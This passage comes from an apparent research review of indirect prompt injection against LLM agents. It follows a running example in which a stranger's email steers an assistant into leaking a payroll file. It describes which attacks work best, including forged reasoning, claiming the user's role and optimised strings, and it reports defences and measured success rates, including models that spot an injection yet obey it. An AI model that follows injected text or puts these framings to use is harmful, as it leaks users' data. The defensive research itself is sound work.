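In the first, the attacker adds a passage written in the style of the target model's private reasoning, ending with the conclusion that the forbidden action is allowed. Against six OpenAI models from 2025, the attack succeeded on about 60% of a standard set of harmful requests, which the models otherwise almost always refused. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. In a test of smaller changes on gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single two-word phrase that is common in the model's reasoning cut success from 61% to 42%, and changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%.

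Those percentages come from jailbreaks, but the attack also worked as an indirect injection. The researchers hid a command to upload a file of credentials in web pages that an agent had to summarise. On its own, the command succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time against the other models. When the researchers added forged reasoning, it succeeded 56–70% of the time against every model tested.

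The other attack used a command in a web page, without forged reasoning. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise the page, which contained a command, again to send away a file of credentials. The researchers kept the command fixed and wrote 212 framings for it. Some stated who was speaking, while others borrowed the formatting of other models' conversations or surrounded the command with meaningless filler. The researchers made 1,000 attempts and measured the command's Userness before the model began its reply.

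Attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user were about a quarter of the total but made up the entire top 5% by Userness, so claiming to be the user is apparently an effective way to raise it. Userness also predicted success among framings that claimed the same role. In a logistic regression that controls for the claimed role, its coefficient is 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about e^0.6, or 1.8.

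### How much the probes explain

A measurement taken before the model writes its first word can predict whether it will give away a file, but this doesn't by itself show that role confusion causes the failure. The usual test would be to change the hidden states along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In forum comments, charlescye, who co-wrote the paper, says that early experiments of this kind gave good results that turned out not to be robust. On this account, the probes measure something downstream of the role feature and don't locate its cause.

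The paper's causal argument is therefore indirect, and resembles economists' use of natural experiments. Userness and success both vary with the framing while the command stays fixed. Success can't cause Userness, because it comes later. charlescye argues that any third factor causing both would have to change with the real tags when the content is fixed, respond to false claims about the speaker, and affect whether the model complies. Anything that met all three conditions would be role perception, or a part of it.

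But at least one other candidate seems to meet them. The network might represent whether a passage is a request it should carry out, regardless of who wrote it. Text in user tags usually is such a request, a framing that mentions the user makes a command look more like one, and a model would be more likely to comply with text it represents this way. If the probes measure this instead, the model may just be treating the stranger's email as something to act on, without mistaking the stranger for Dana. It leaks the payroll file either way, but the two faults might need different training.

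The evidence for forged reasoning is even weaker. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. But those attempts mix original passages with rewritten ones, and the rewriting changed many things at once. charlescye concedes that CoTness doesn't predict success well among passages of the same style.

Ye and colleagues also go too far when they write that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal space. Their probes learned to identify the tags around neutral text from its hidden states, so the tags must leave some trace. Moving user messages into tool tags also lowered Userness in gpt-oss-20b, though only by 12 points. A more careful conclusion is that when style and tags conflict, style influences the feature these probes detect much more than tags do. Other features might still record the true source,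 and researchers could look for them by training a probe on examples in which style and tag disagree.

Another limitation is that the researchers could probe only models with public weights, because a probe needs access to hidden states. The four they chose have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 exfiltration attempts used only the smallest. They could not probe o4-mini or the GPT-5 models, which almost always ignored the plain injected command. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising familiar attacks. That may well be right, and a study of surface heuristics in the next section supports it, but nobody has checked it inside the models that resist best.

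### Models that notice an attack and comply

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey adapted five internal measurements to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 injections, of which 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma, and compared them with 1,000 harmless prompts. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

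| Measurement | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker, which measures attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield, a probe trained to detect injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe separates successful attacks from harmless text better than it separates failed attacks, as role confusion predicts, although the difference is small on Gemma. PIShield separates failed attacks better than successful ones, plausibly because the model tends to notice and ignore injections that are easy to recognise.

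This only partly supports Ye and colleagues. The role probe measured Systemness, whereas the exfiltration experiment had measured Userness. More importantly, the trusted task and the untrusted text were both in the user's message, so the model had no role tag between them to follow or ignore. Attention Tracker's high scores are also less surprising than they look, because a model can hardly carry out an injected command without attending to it.

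Gupta and Tembey also report a result from Dong and colleagues that role confusion does not explain well. Dong's group studied 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B met an injection and a probe detected a sign of it in the hidden states. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend itself. Some failures therefore happen after the model recognises the risk, and better training seems more likely to fix these than failures where the model never registers the source. Probe results in general need some caution, because other work that Gupta and Tembey cite found injection probes that relied on the length of a text or the position of the injection.

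### Attaching the source to every token

In an ordinary model, only the tags at the edges of a passage mark its source. The network has to carry that information to each word of a long email, where it competes with writing style as a cue to the source. Some researchers have tried to remove this competition by marking every token with its source.

They do this at the network's first step, which looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The word "send" normally has the same embedding whether Dana or a stranger wrote it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second set of numbers that depends on the source. For a token *x* with source label *h*, the network receives

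e = E_tok[x] + E_seg[h]

where *h* is 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The harness supplies the labels, and the model learns the four label vectors during fine-tuning. The method adds almost nothing to the size of the model.

For their main injection tests, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with and without the label vectors on two datasets. One contained ordinary instructions and answers, and the other also contained injected instructions, which the model learned to ignore. All four versions used special markers to separate instructions from data. The attacks were meant to make the model print a particular word. The injected text appeared at both ends of the data, which it had not done in the training examples.

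| Training data | Average attack success, markers only | Average attack success, markers and label vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 49% | 39% |
| Examples with injections to ignore | 17% | 10% |

Training made more difference than the labels, and the two together worked best. The attacks were static and fairly similar to those in the training data.

Two further results make it less clear that the labels work as intended. Without the special markers, attacks on models trained on ordinary examples succeeded about 75% of the time, with or without label vectors. Wu and colleagues also tested giving the data the user's label. On a Llama-3 model with ordinary training, the simplest attack succeeded 18% of the time with the correct label, 24% with the wrong one, and 36% when the model was trained without label vectors. Most of the improvement remained with the wrong label, so it must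 have come from some other effect of training with labels. The correct label mattered more for a model trained to respect an instruction hierarchy. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time with the correct label, 23% with the wrong one, and 16% on the version with no labels.

The labels helped somewhat against attackers who revise their attempts. When GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the injections, label vectors cut attack success from 60% to 43%, from 87% to 65% and from 35% to 30% for models with three kinds of training. Even the reduced rates are far too high for Dana's inbox. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded against the labelled models almost every time, but they are a poor test of the method because they arrive in the user's own message, which a correct label would not mark as untrusted.

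### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, keep the idea of marking every token but replace the learned vector with a rotation. Instructions keep their usual embeddings. For data, the network takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new pair has the same length and is at right angles to the old one, so "send" in a stranger's email starts out very different from "send" in Dana's request. The rotation is fixed, but the model has to learn what rotated tokens mean. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of which contained attacks. This took at most two or three hours per model on eight high-end processors.

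Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in models that had the same training but were given only markers and a written explanation of which part was data. The average attack success rate across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters also fell on static tests of indirect injection.

| Test | Markers only | Rotated data |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, injections in text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
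| BIPIA, injections in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

The averages hide large differences between models. In the third test, attack success fell from 33% to 10% for Mistral 7B but hardly changed for Llama 2 7B, at 44%. On average, label vectors like those Wu and colleagues use did little or no better than markers in each of the four tests. Utility mostly stayed close to that of the ordinary models. One exception was Mistral, which answered only 25% of the separation test's questions when they were among its instructions, down from 45%, although its score on a general helpfulness test rose slightly.

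Probe results may explain why the rotation worked better. In the rotated models, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly from the start, and separation stayed high in later layers. With label vectors, separation also started out perfect but then fell to about the level of an ordinary model. The network seems to lose a small added vector more easily than a rotation.

The ordinary models in this comparison also separated instructions from data fairly reliably after several layers. This is further evidence that a model can represent a passage's source in its hidden states but fail to act on it. However, the prompts had a fixed layout, so a probe may have succeeded by detecting a token's position.

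Zverev and colleagues also changed the internal marking to see how the model's behaviour would change, which Ye and colleagues could not do convincingly. In 1,000 cases, Zverev's team gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions without changing the words or their position. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often, so the marking does cause some of the resistance. But the model evidently still used other cues, because if it had relied on the marking alone, the change should have taken it from almost never following the injection to almost always following it.

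The tests of ASIDE used only static attacks and single exchanges. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tests a more recent design, a network in which the application labels each token with its origin, against stronger attacks. Both attacks use full access to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of them, GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to obey. After 2,000 steps of optimisation, the origin labels still reduced the success of both attacks by more than a factor of ten. The paper's explanation is that no wording can change a label the application has set.

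That is true and encouraging, but an attacker doesn't need to change the label if some wording makes the network act on the text anyway. The attacks in this test also looked for a single string that would work across many cases. Someone who wants one firm's payroll file has an easier problem, because the string only has to work for one email and one assistant.

Agents pose another problem for any system of labels. Suppose Dana's assistant reads the stranger's email and writes in its notes that the next step is to open the payroll file. Wu and colleagues' scheme would label the note as the model's own output, which is accurate but hides that the plan came from the stranger. ASIDE covers only single exchanges, so it doesn't address this problem.

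Even a perfect boundary would not stop every attack. Pant and colleagues compare injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as though it were code. Processors gained a way to mark memory as data that must never run. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of the program's own code, and security engineers had to add further layers of protection. An email to Dana could likewise contain no instruction and only state that a supplier's bank details have changed. An assistant that correctly treats this as information could still pay the wrong account.

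### How to tell a training fault from an architectural one

None of these measurements shows that an ordinary network can't keep track of sources. In principle, a network could learn to copy the information from a tag to every word inside that tag. GPT-4 improved after a change of prompt, and Qwen3-8B often identifies a risk but doesn't act on it. Both results suggest that models often have more information about the source than they use. Supporters of the training view can reasonably say that developers haven't yet trained models to use that information.

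Supporters of the harness view can point out that style outweighed tags in all four models that Ye and colleagues probed, which came from three developers. charlescye suspects that models learn most of their habits about roles in pretraining, from enormous amounts of text in which style is a good guide to who is speaking, and that these habits would be hard to override with later training. If so, the fault would come from training, but developers would find it hard to remove at the stage where most safety training happens.

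An experiment with four groups, much like the comparison in Wu and colleagues' paper, would separate these explanations. Half the models would have the ordinary architecture, and half would have one that marks the source of every token. Within each half, some models would get ordinary training, and the rest would get training in which style doesn't predict source. That training would include chatty requests inside tool outputs, which the models should treat as data, and dry, document-like text from the user, which they should follow. All four groups would need the same amount of data and computing power.

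The researchers would then test the models on writing styles that did not appear in any of their training data, and let the attackers adapt. They would also change only the source label or tag and see whether the models' behaviour changed.

| Which models resist unfamiliar attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary architecture, if the training breaks the link between style and source | Present training is at fault |
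| Marked architecture only, with either kind of training | The architecture is at fault |
| Marked architecture only, and only with the new training | Both are at fault |
| None | Neither change is enough, and the harness must provide the protection |

Wu and colleagues found that training and labels each helped and that combining them worked best, so their results tentatively support using both. But their attacks resembled the training examples, so the models may have learned only to spot that type of attack, not to use the source of the text. Wu and colleagues had no role probes to check this. Ye and colleagues propose using their probes for this kind of check.

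If role habits do form in pretraining, the experiment would have to start there, which takes a lot of compute for anything but a small model. Starting with finished models would take less compute and could still give a clear answer if the ordinary architecture passed. If it failed, the cause could be either the architecture or new training that came too late, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

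## Experiments that train models to ignore instructions in data

The most direct way to test whether training can fix indirect prompt injection is to train a model against injections and measure how well it resists new ones. Researchers usually plant an instruction in the data of many training examples and reward the model for doing the real task as if the instruction weren't there. The experiments differ mainly in where the planted instructions come from and what the training rewards.

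### The instruction hierarchy

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an early and influential version of this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared existing models to an operating system that gives every program full privileges, so that a stranger's text has as much power as the developer's. They trained GPT-3.5 to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool messages, using artificial conversations in which messages of different ranks conflicted. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy example responses, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good responses. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini and added a rank for developers between the system and the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference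 Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five ranks and treats violations near the top as more serious.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, write the rule as a formula. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go down the ranking. If C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if any response is in both sets
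B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

So the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if that doesn't break a higher-ranked one. This works well when a user asks for something the developer has forbidden, but it doesn't quite cover Dana's email. She asked for a summary, and the assistant can write one and also send the payroll file, as the stranger asked. The two requests don't conflict, so read literally, the formula allows both. OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, since its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. To do that, a model needs not only a ranking but also a rule that tool output can't start a new task unless the user has delegated that decision.

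Hierarchy training also relies on the harness to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once text has a privileged tag, the training itself gives that text more influence. If Dana's harness saved part of a stranger's email as a memory and later put it in the system prompt, better hierarchy training might make the assistant more likely to obey that text. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that their hierarchy-trained model was easier to attack with a wrong source label than with no label.

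### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks, instructions and data. Ordinary code first marks the boundary between them with reserved tokens. It also deletes anything in the data that looks like one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until none remain, so an attacker can't hide one token inside another.

The second part is fine-tuning. Half of the examples are ordinary instructions with their answers. For another quarter, the researchers took an instruction from a different example and added it to the end of the data. For the rest, they put a fake answer to the real task before the added instruction, so that the first task seemed to be over and a new one seemed to have begun. The target output was always the answer to the real instruction. If *x* is the contaminated input and *y_w* the wanted answer, training minimises

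L = −log p(y_w | x)

The researchers then tried to make the models print the word "Hacked" in 208 test cases. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against ordinary Llama-7B and Mistral-7B models, and at most 2% of the time after StruQ training, which barely changed the models' utility. Stronger attacks succeeded more often against the StruQ-trained models. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes injections and revises them after each failure. TAP succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for an effective string, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

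About two-thirds of TAP's injections against the trained models were closely related to the user's task. For example, when the task was to run some code, the injection was a line of code that printed the word. The injections in the training data were unrelated to the task, so the models had probably learned to ignore text that was out of place more than text that came from the wrong source.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training objective, which rewards one good answer but never identifies a bad one. There are millions of acceptable ways to summarise Dana's mail. Making one of them more likely does little to make the call for the payroll file less likely. SecAlign therefore gives the model a wanted response *y_w* and an unwanted response *y_l* to the same input, and trains it to prefer the first:

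L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train models on human preferences. In Dana's case, *x* is her request together with the six messages, *y_w* is a summary, and *y_l* is the call to open the payroll file. π_θ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π_ref gives those of a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β controls how far the model may move away from the copy, and the researchers set it to 0.1.

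At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the outer bracket is 0, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If training then lowers the log-probability of the payroll call by 50 and leaves that of the summary unchanged, the bracket becomes 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the loss falls to about 0.007. In an experiment on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of unwanted responses to −140, while SecAlign lowered it to −300 without making the wanted responses less likely.

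The real training examples were simpler than Dana's inbox. They were questions and short tasks, with no tools, and each injection was an instruction from another example. The unwanted response was just the correct answer to that other example, so nobody had to write attacks or label responses by hand. Chen and colleagues then attacked the trained models with three methods that optimise the injected text. These are the success rates of the strongest method in each case:

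| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign's training included none of these methods, so it is encouraging that a model trained only on crude attacks resisted much better ones. Neither model lost utility on a general test. However, the attacker's goal was always to make the model begin its answer with one word, which is very different from stealing a file in several steps.

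The same research group later used an improved version, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), to train a 70-billion-parameter model meant for use in agents. The new version puts each injection at a random position in the data, whereas SecAlign always put it at the end. The model itself also generates the wanted and unwanted responses, so that training doesn't needlessly change its writing style. The next section covers attacks designed against defences like these, such as those in *May I have your Attention?* (2025).

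### Shortcuts

If the planted instruction always comes last in training, a model can do just as well by ignoring whatever comes last as by ignoring instructions in data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts in Llama-3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. The test prompts contained no attacks, so any refusal was a mistake.

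The most revealing test put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt and asked the model to answer both. The table shows how often the model gave no recognisable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model and training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6% | 90% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 4% | 34% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2% | 62% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1% | 90% |

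The Llama results are weaker evidence against the training than they seem, because the prompt put the second question in a separate section labelled "input", the usual name for data in these formats, and both kinds of training teach a model not to answer questions in the data. The model was still wrong, because the main instruction asked for both answers, but its mistake was about whether the user wanted the question in the data answered. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the instruction itself, so those results are good evidence that the model had learned to ignore instructions because they came at the end of a prompt. In a further test with five questions, the response rate of the StruQ version of Mistral fell sharply from the second question onwards, while ordinary Mistral's stayed about the same.

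If Dana's assistant had this fault, it might leave the sixth message out of her summary. It might also be more likely to follow an injection in the first message than its test scores suggest. Meta-SecAlign's random positions should help with this, although Li and colleagues tested only the earlier methods.

The evidence for their other two shortcuts is weaker. They had each model classify 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The trained models wrongly flagged prompts as injections at most 12.4 percentage points more often than the untrained ones, and the SecAlign version of Mistral never did. The rise of up to 50 percentage points that the researchers highlight comes from separate detectors, such as LakeraGuard, whose false alarms went from 9% to 59%. StruQ and SecAlign don't train a model to classify prompts, so this test is a poor guide to how models trained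 with them would handle Dana's mail.

The researchers also argue that training harms performance on unfamiliar topics. But for three of the four trained models, the average scores they report are the same as those from the two-question test, so these scores may just reflect the position problem again.

### Losing the data along with the attack

A model can also resist an injection by omitting the suspicious text. This doesn't raise the attack success rate, but it matters if the user needs the text. If Dana asks for a translation of the supplier's enquiry, the translation should include the injected paragraph, which she may well want to read.

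In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed 1,168 test cases in which obeying the planted text, processing it as data and dropping it lead to different outputs. In one, the model has to list the universities in a passage about a research grant, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. If the model obeys, its answer includes "California". If it treats the question as data, Stanford is on the list, and if it drops the question, Stanford is missing. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't answer the planted question, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't drop the planted text.

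| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| The same, with SecAlign training | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| The same, with SecAlign training | 99.3% | 71.0% |

Training taught the SecAlign models here, which are from the Meta-SecAlign project, to process some of the text they had previously obeyed. In the cases where ordinary Llama 3.1 8B answered the planted question, the trained version correctly handled the question as data 54% of the time and ignored it 37% of the time. DefensiveTokens, another defence, allowed almost as few successful attacks on that model, so an ordinary injection test would rate the two defences about equally. But DefensiveTokens handled the question correctly in only 27% of these cases and ignored it in 60%.

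In 252 agent scenarios, the 70B model trained with SecAlign had 98% security but only 32% fidelity. SecAlign explains only part of the low fidelity, because fidelity was only 44% before the training.

How much fidelity to give up for security depends on what each is worth. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or remove it. If a successful attack costs C_sec and losing harmless text costs C_fid, the system should remove the passage when the probability that it is an attack exceeds

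τ = C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If a lost sentence costs Dana's firm £1 and a leaked payroll file costs £9,999, the assistant should drop any passage with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. Its summaries would probably be patchy. Limits on tools can make such a cautious model more useful. If the harness removes the sending tool while the assistant reads, a successful injection costs much less, so the assistant can keep more of the text.

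The formula leaves out the best option, which is to keep the text and not obey it. Training can encourage this. Hermon's group further trained the 8B SecAlign model with DPO to prefer processing the planted text to ignoring it, and ignoring it to obeying it. On document editing tasks, which were left out of this training, the model dropped the planted text in 17% of cases, down from 54%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. Much of the loss of fidelity therefore came from what SecAlign's training rewarded, and security didn't require it. However, the planted text was fixed in advance, and an attacker who can revise it might find it easier to fool a model that reads suspicious text more carefully.

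### IH-Challenge

In OpenAI's recent work on the instruction hierarchy, Guo and colleagues try to prevent shortcuts from the start and describe three pitfalls. A model may fail a test because the task is too hard, and training would then penalize it for the wrong thing. Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, so a language model that grades the answers may make mistakes, which the model in training can learn to exploit. A model can also score well by refusing anything that looks like an attack.

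The IH-Challenge dataset therefore uses very simple tasks that a short Python script can grade. A typical task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN or to answer only in valid JSON (a standard data format), and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. During training, another language model, the attacker, writes this message. It tests whether the message makes the current version of the model break the rule, and keeps revising the message until it decides to stop or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the script's grades determine its reward. As the model improves, the attacker has to find better messages.

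To discourage refusals, some tasks only look forbidden. For example, the instruction might give the model a password and say that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. Without these tasks, the model's average robustness score was slightly higher (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations was lower (61% instead of 77%).

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini in this way and compared it with the original.

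| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The second row is impressive because keeping a PIN secret has little in common with handling an inbox, where some of these injections try to get the agent to send malicious emails. The model seems to have learned something about which instructions take priority that applies well beyond its training tasks. But the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and a perfect score on it can't show how much the model could still improve.

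Judging by the last two rows, people are likely to find the new model's ordinary answers somewhat worse, although its scores on hard science and mathematics questions didn't fall. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which seems too favorable.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers could revise their messages as often as they liked. They broke the original model on 36.2% of their assigned tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks were again things like protecting a PIN, so we can't assume that attacks on an email agent would succeed at the same rates.

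A language model trained to attack was more worrying. The researchers took a version of GPT-5 without safety training and rewarded it for breaking the trained model, which was held fixed. The attacker's success rate started low but kept climbing, though a checker on the answers slowed the climb considerably. Developers can also train against the new attacks, but that only helps later versions of the model.

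### PIPETTE

More attacks in the training data don't necessarily make a better defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness of trained models to attack examples built from a handful of handwritten templates. An automated attacker can produce thousands of examples, but they may all be variations of the same trick.

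He and colleagues tested this in *PIPETTE*. They used two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained copies of the model on each collection, then tested each copy in 40 AgentDojo cases against three unfamiliar attacks, two of which adapted to the model. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, and includes a third collection from the researchers' own attacker.

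| Source of the attacks | Number collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

With reinforcement learning, training on PISmith's larger collection of injections produced a much weaker defender than training on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this to PISmith finding a few tricks that worked and reusing them on more tasks. They estimated how well the tricks in each collection explained an attack of a kind that neither collection contained. For both collections, the estimate stopped rising early, although the attackers kept adding successful injections.

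The explanation is plausible, but the comparison used only 40 cases, so the gap between 27.5% and 47.5% is eight cases. With supervised fine-tuning, the order reversed by one case. On Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's collection was worse under both kinds of training, but only by one or two cases.

PIPETTE's own attacker gets an extra reward for finding new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. A program then breaks these descriptions down into a dictionary of basic strategies. For each new injection, another model estimates how fully the dictionary explains it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the extra reward is

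r = S × (1 − E)

where *S* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *E* is the estimate. A thousand rewordings of a known trick earn almost nothing. A successful attack that the dictionary only half explains earns 0.5, and its strategy then goes into the dictionary, so repeating it stops paying. Nobody has checked these estimates against human judgement.

Supervised fine-tuning on this collection gave the lowest attack rates in the table, but it also made the models less useful. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 30%. Reinforcement learning reduced usefulness less, but a single reward for the whole run doesn't identify which step was wrong, so the researchers made two changes to the training.

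One approach was to teach the model to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool output tries to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's task. Under the second check, an email can supply information for Dana's summary but can't authorise a new goal, a rule that OpenAI's formula lacks.

The other change was to reward individual tokens. During training the developer knows which text is the injection, and can ask how likely each token would have been if a note had told the model to ignore that text (*z*⁺) or to obey it (*z*⁻). The reward for a token *y* is based on

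r(y) = log [ π(y | H, z⁺) / π(y | H, z⁻) ]

where *H* is everything the model has read and written so far. Suppose the assistant starts to write the call for the payroll file. If the first token of that call has probability 0.001 under the note to ignore the injection and 0.5 under the note to obey it, its score is log 0.002, or about −6.2. A word of the summary with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 scores about +1.4. The model can thus learn which words in a run came from the stranger's request without learning to give up on the task. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training.

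Finally, the researchers attacked the trained models with TAP and with a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising injections. Each had about 250 attempts per case. The genetic search was the stronger attack on every model, with these success rates:

| Model | No added training | Earlier method | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
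| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | – | 10% |

TAP attacks succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time against the PIPETTE models. Without attacks, the utility of all three models stayed within about one percentage point of the original. But under the genetic search attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 90% of users' tasks, down from 97.5%.

OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b, the model in the last row, to follow its instruction hierarchy, but the genetic search still broke the model in 37 of 40 cases. More training of a better kind reduced that to four.

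### How far the resistance generalises

These experiments show that resistance can extend well beyond the training examples. SecAlign models resisted optimised attacks after training only on crude ones, and GPT-5 Mini learned from toy tasks to ignore injections aimed at agents. These results would be surprising if models could only memorise attacks. They support the weak training view and suggest that some earlier defences performed poorly partly because of their training data.

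*CoDeL* (2026) gives further support by training an attacker and a defender together, so that each improves in response to the other. On two sets of attacks that adapt to the model under test, attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, against 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign. The CoDeL defender had not seen these attacks, but it had trained on AgentDojo, whose tasks both attack sets use. PIPETTE's results are more persuasive because it trained on a different benchmark, AgentDyn. However, AgentDyn is an extension of AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, so a firm whose agent uses unusual tools can't be sure of the same resistance.

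A model that resists injected instructions in one part of its context window may not resist them in another. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message but 53% of the time in retrieved text. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on retrieved text cut the success rate of attacks there from 65.5% to 6.1%. Training the model on both retrieved text and tool output still left an average success rate of 13.9% across placements. If the model had learned to follow only the user's instructions, placement should matter much less.

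Fixed test sets can miss such weaknesses almost entirely. AgentDojo's static attacks had an average success rate of 0.52% against the SecOPD version of Qwen3.6-27B and 0.48% against the PIPETTE version. Under the genetic search, the rates were 30% and 5%.

Small models make the results harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B completes only about 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it probably fail because the model can't do what the attacker asks. The larger Qwen model was far easier to hijack before training. More capable models may also learn the intended rule more easily, and PIPETTE's results on the 27-billion-parameter model are a hopeful sign. But of the experiments described here, only IH-Challenge and the original hierarchy work trained commercial models, and IH-Challenge's best evidence about agents comes from a static test.

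The small number of test cases also limits what the results can show. TAP broke the PIPETTE version of Llama in 0 of 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. To be 95% confident that attacks succeed in fewer than one case in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent cases with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no stronger than those tested. He and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the adaptive attacks, and acknowledge that attacks might succeed more often with a larger budget. Someone who wants Dana's payroll file could use a much better model and make far more than 250 attempts.

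## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 essay on military ciphers. The rule suits indirect prompt injection because someone who wants Dana's payroll file can read the paper that describes her firm's detector. A static test leaves out such attackers, so it mainly shows how well a defence works against people who have never studied it.

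### The precedent from image recognition

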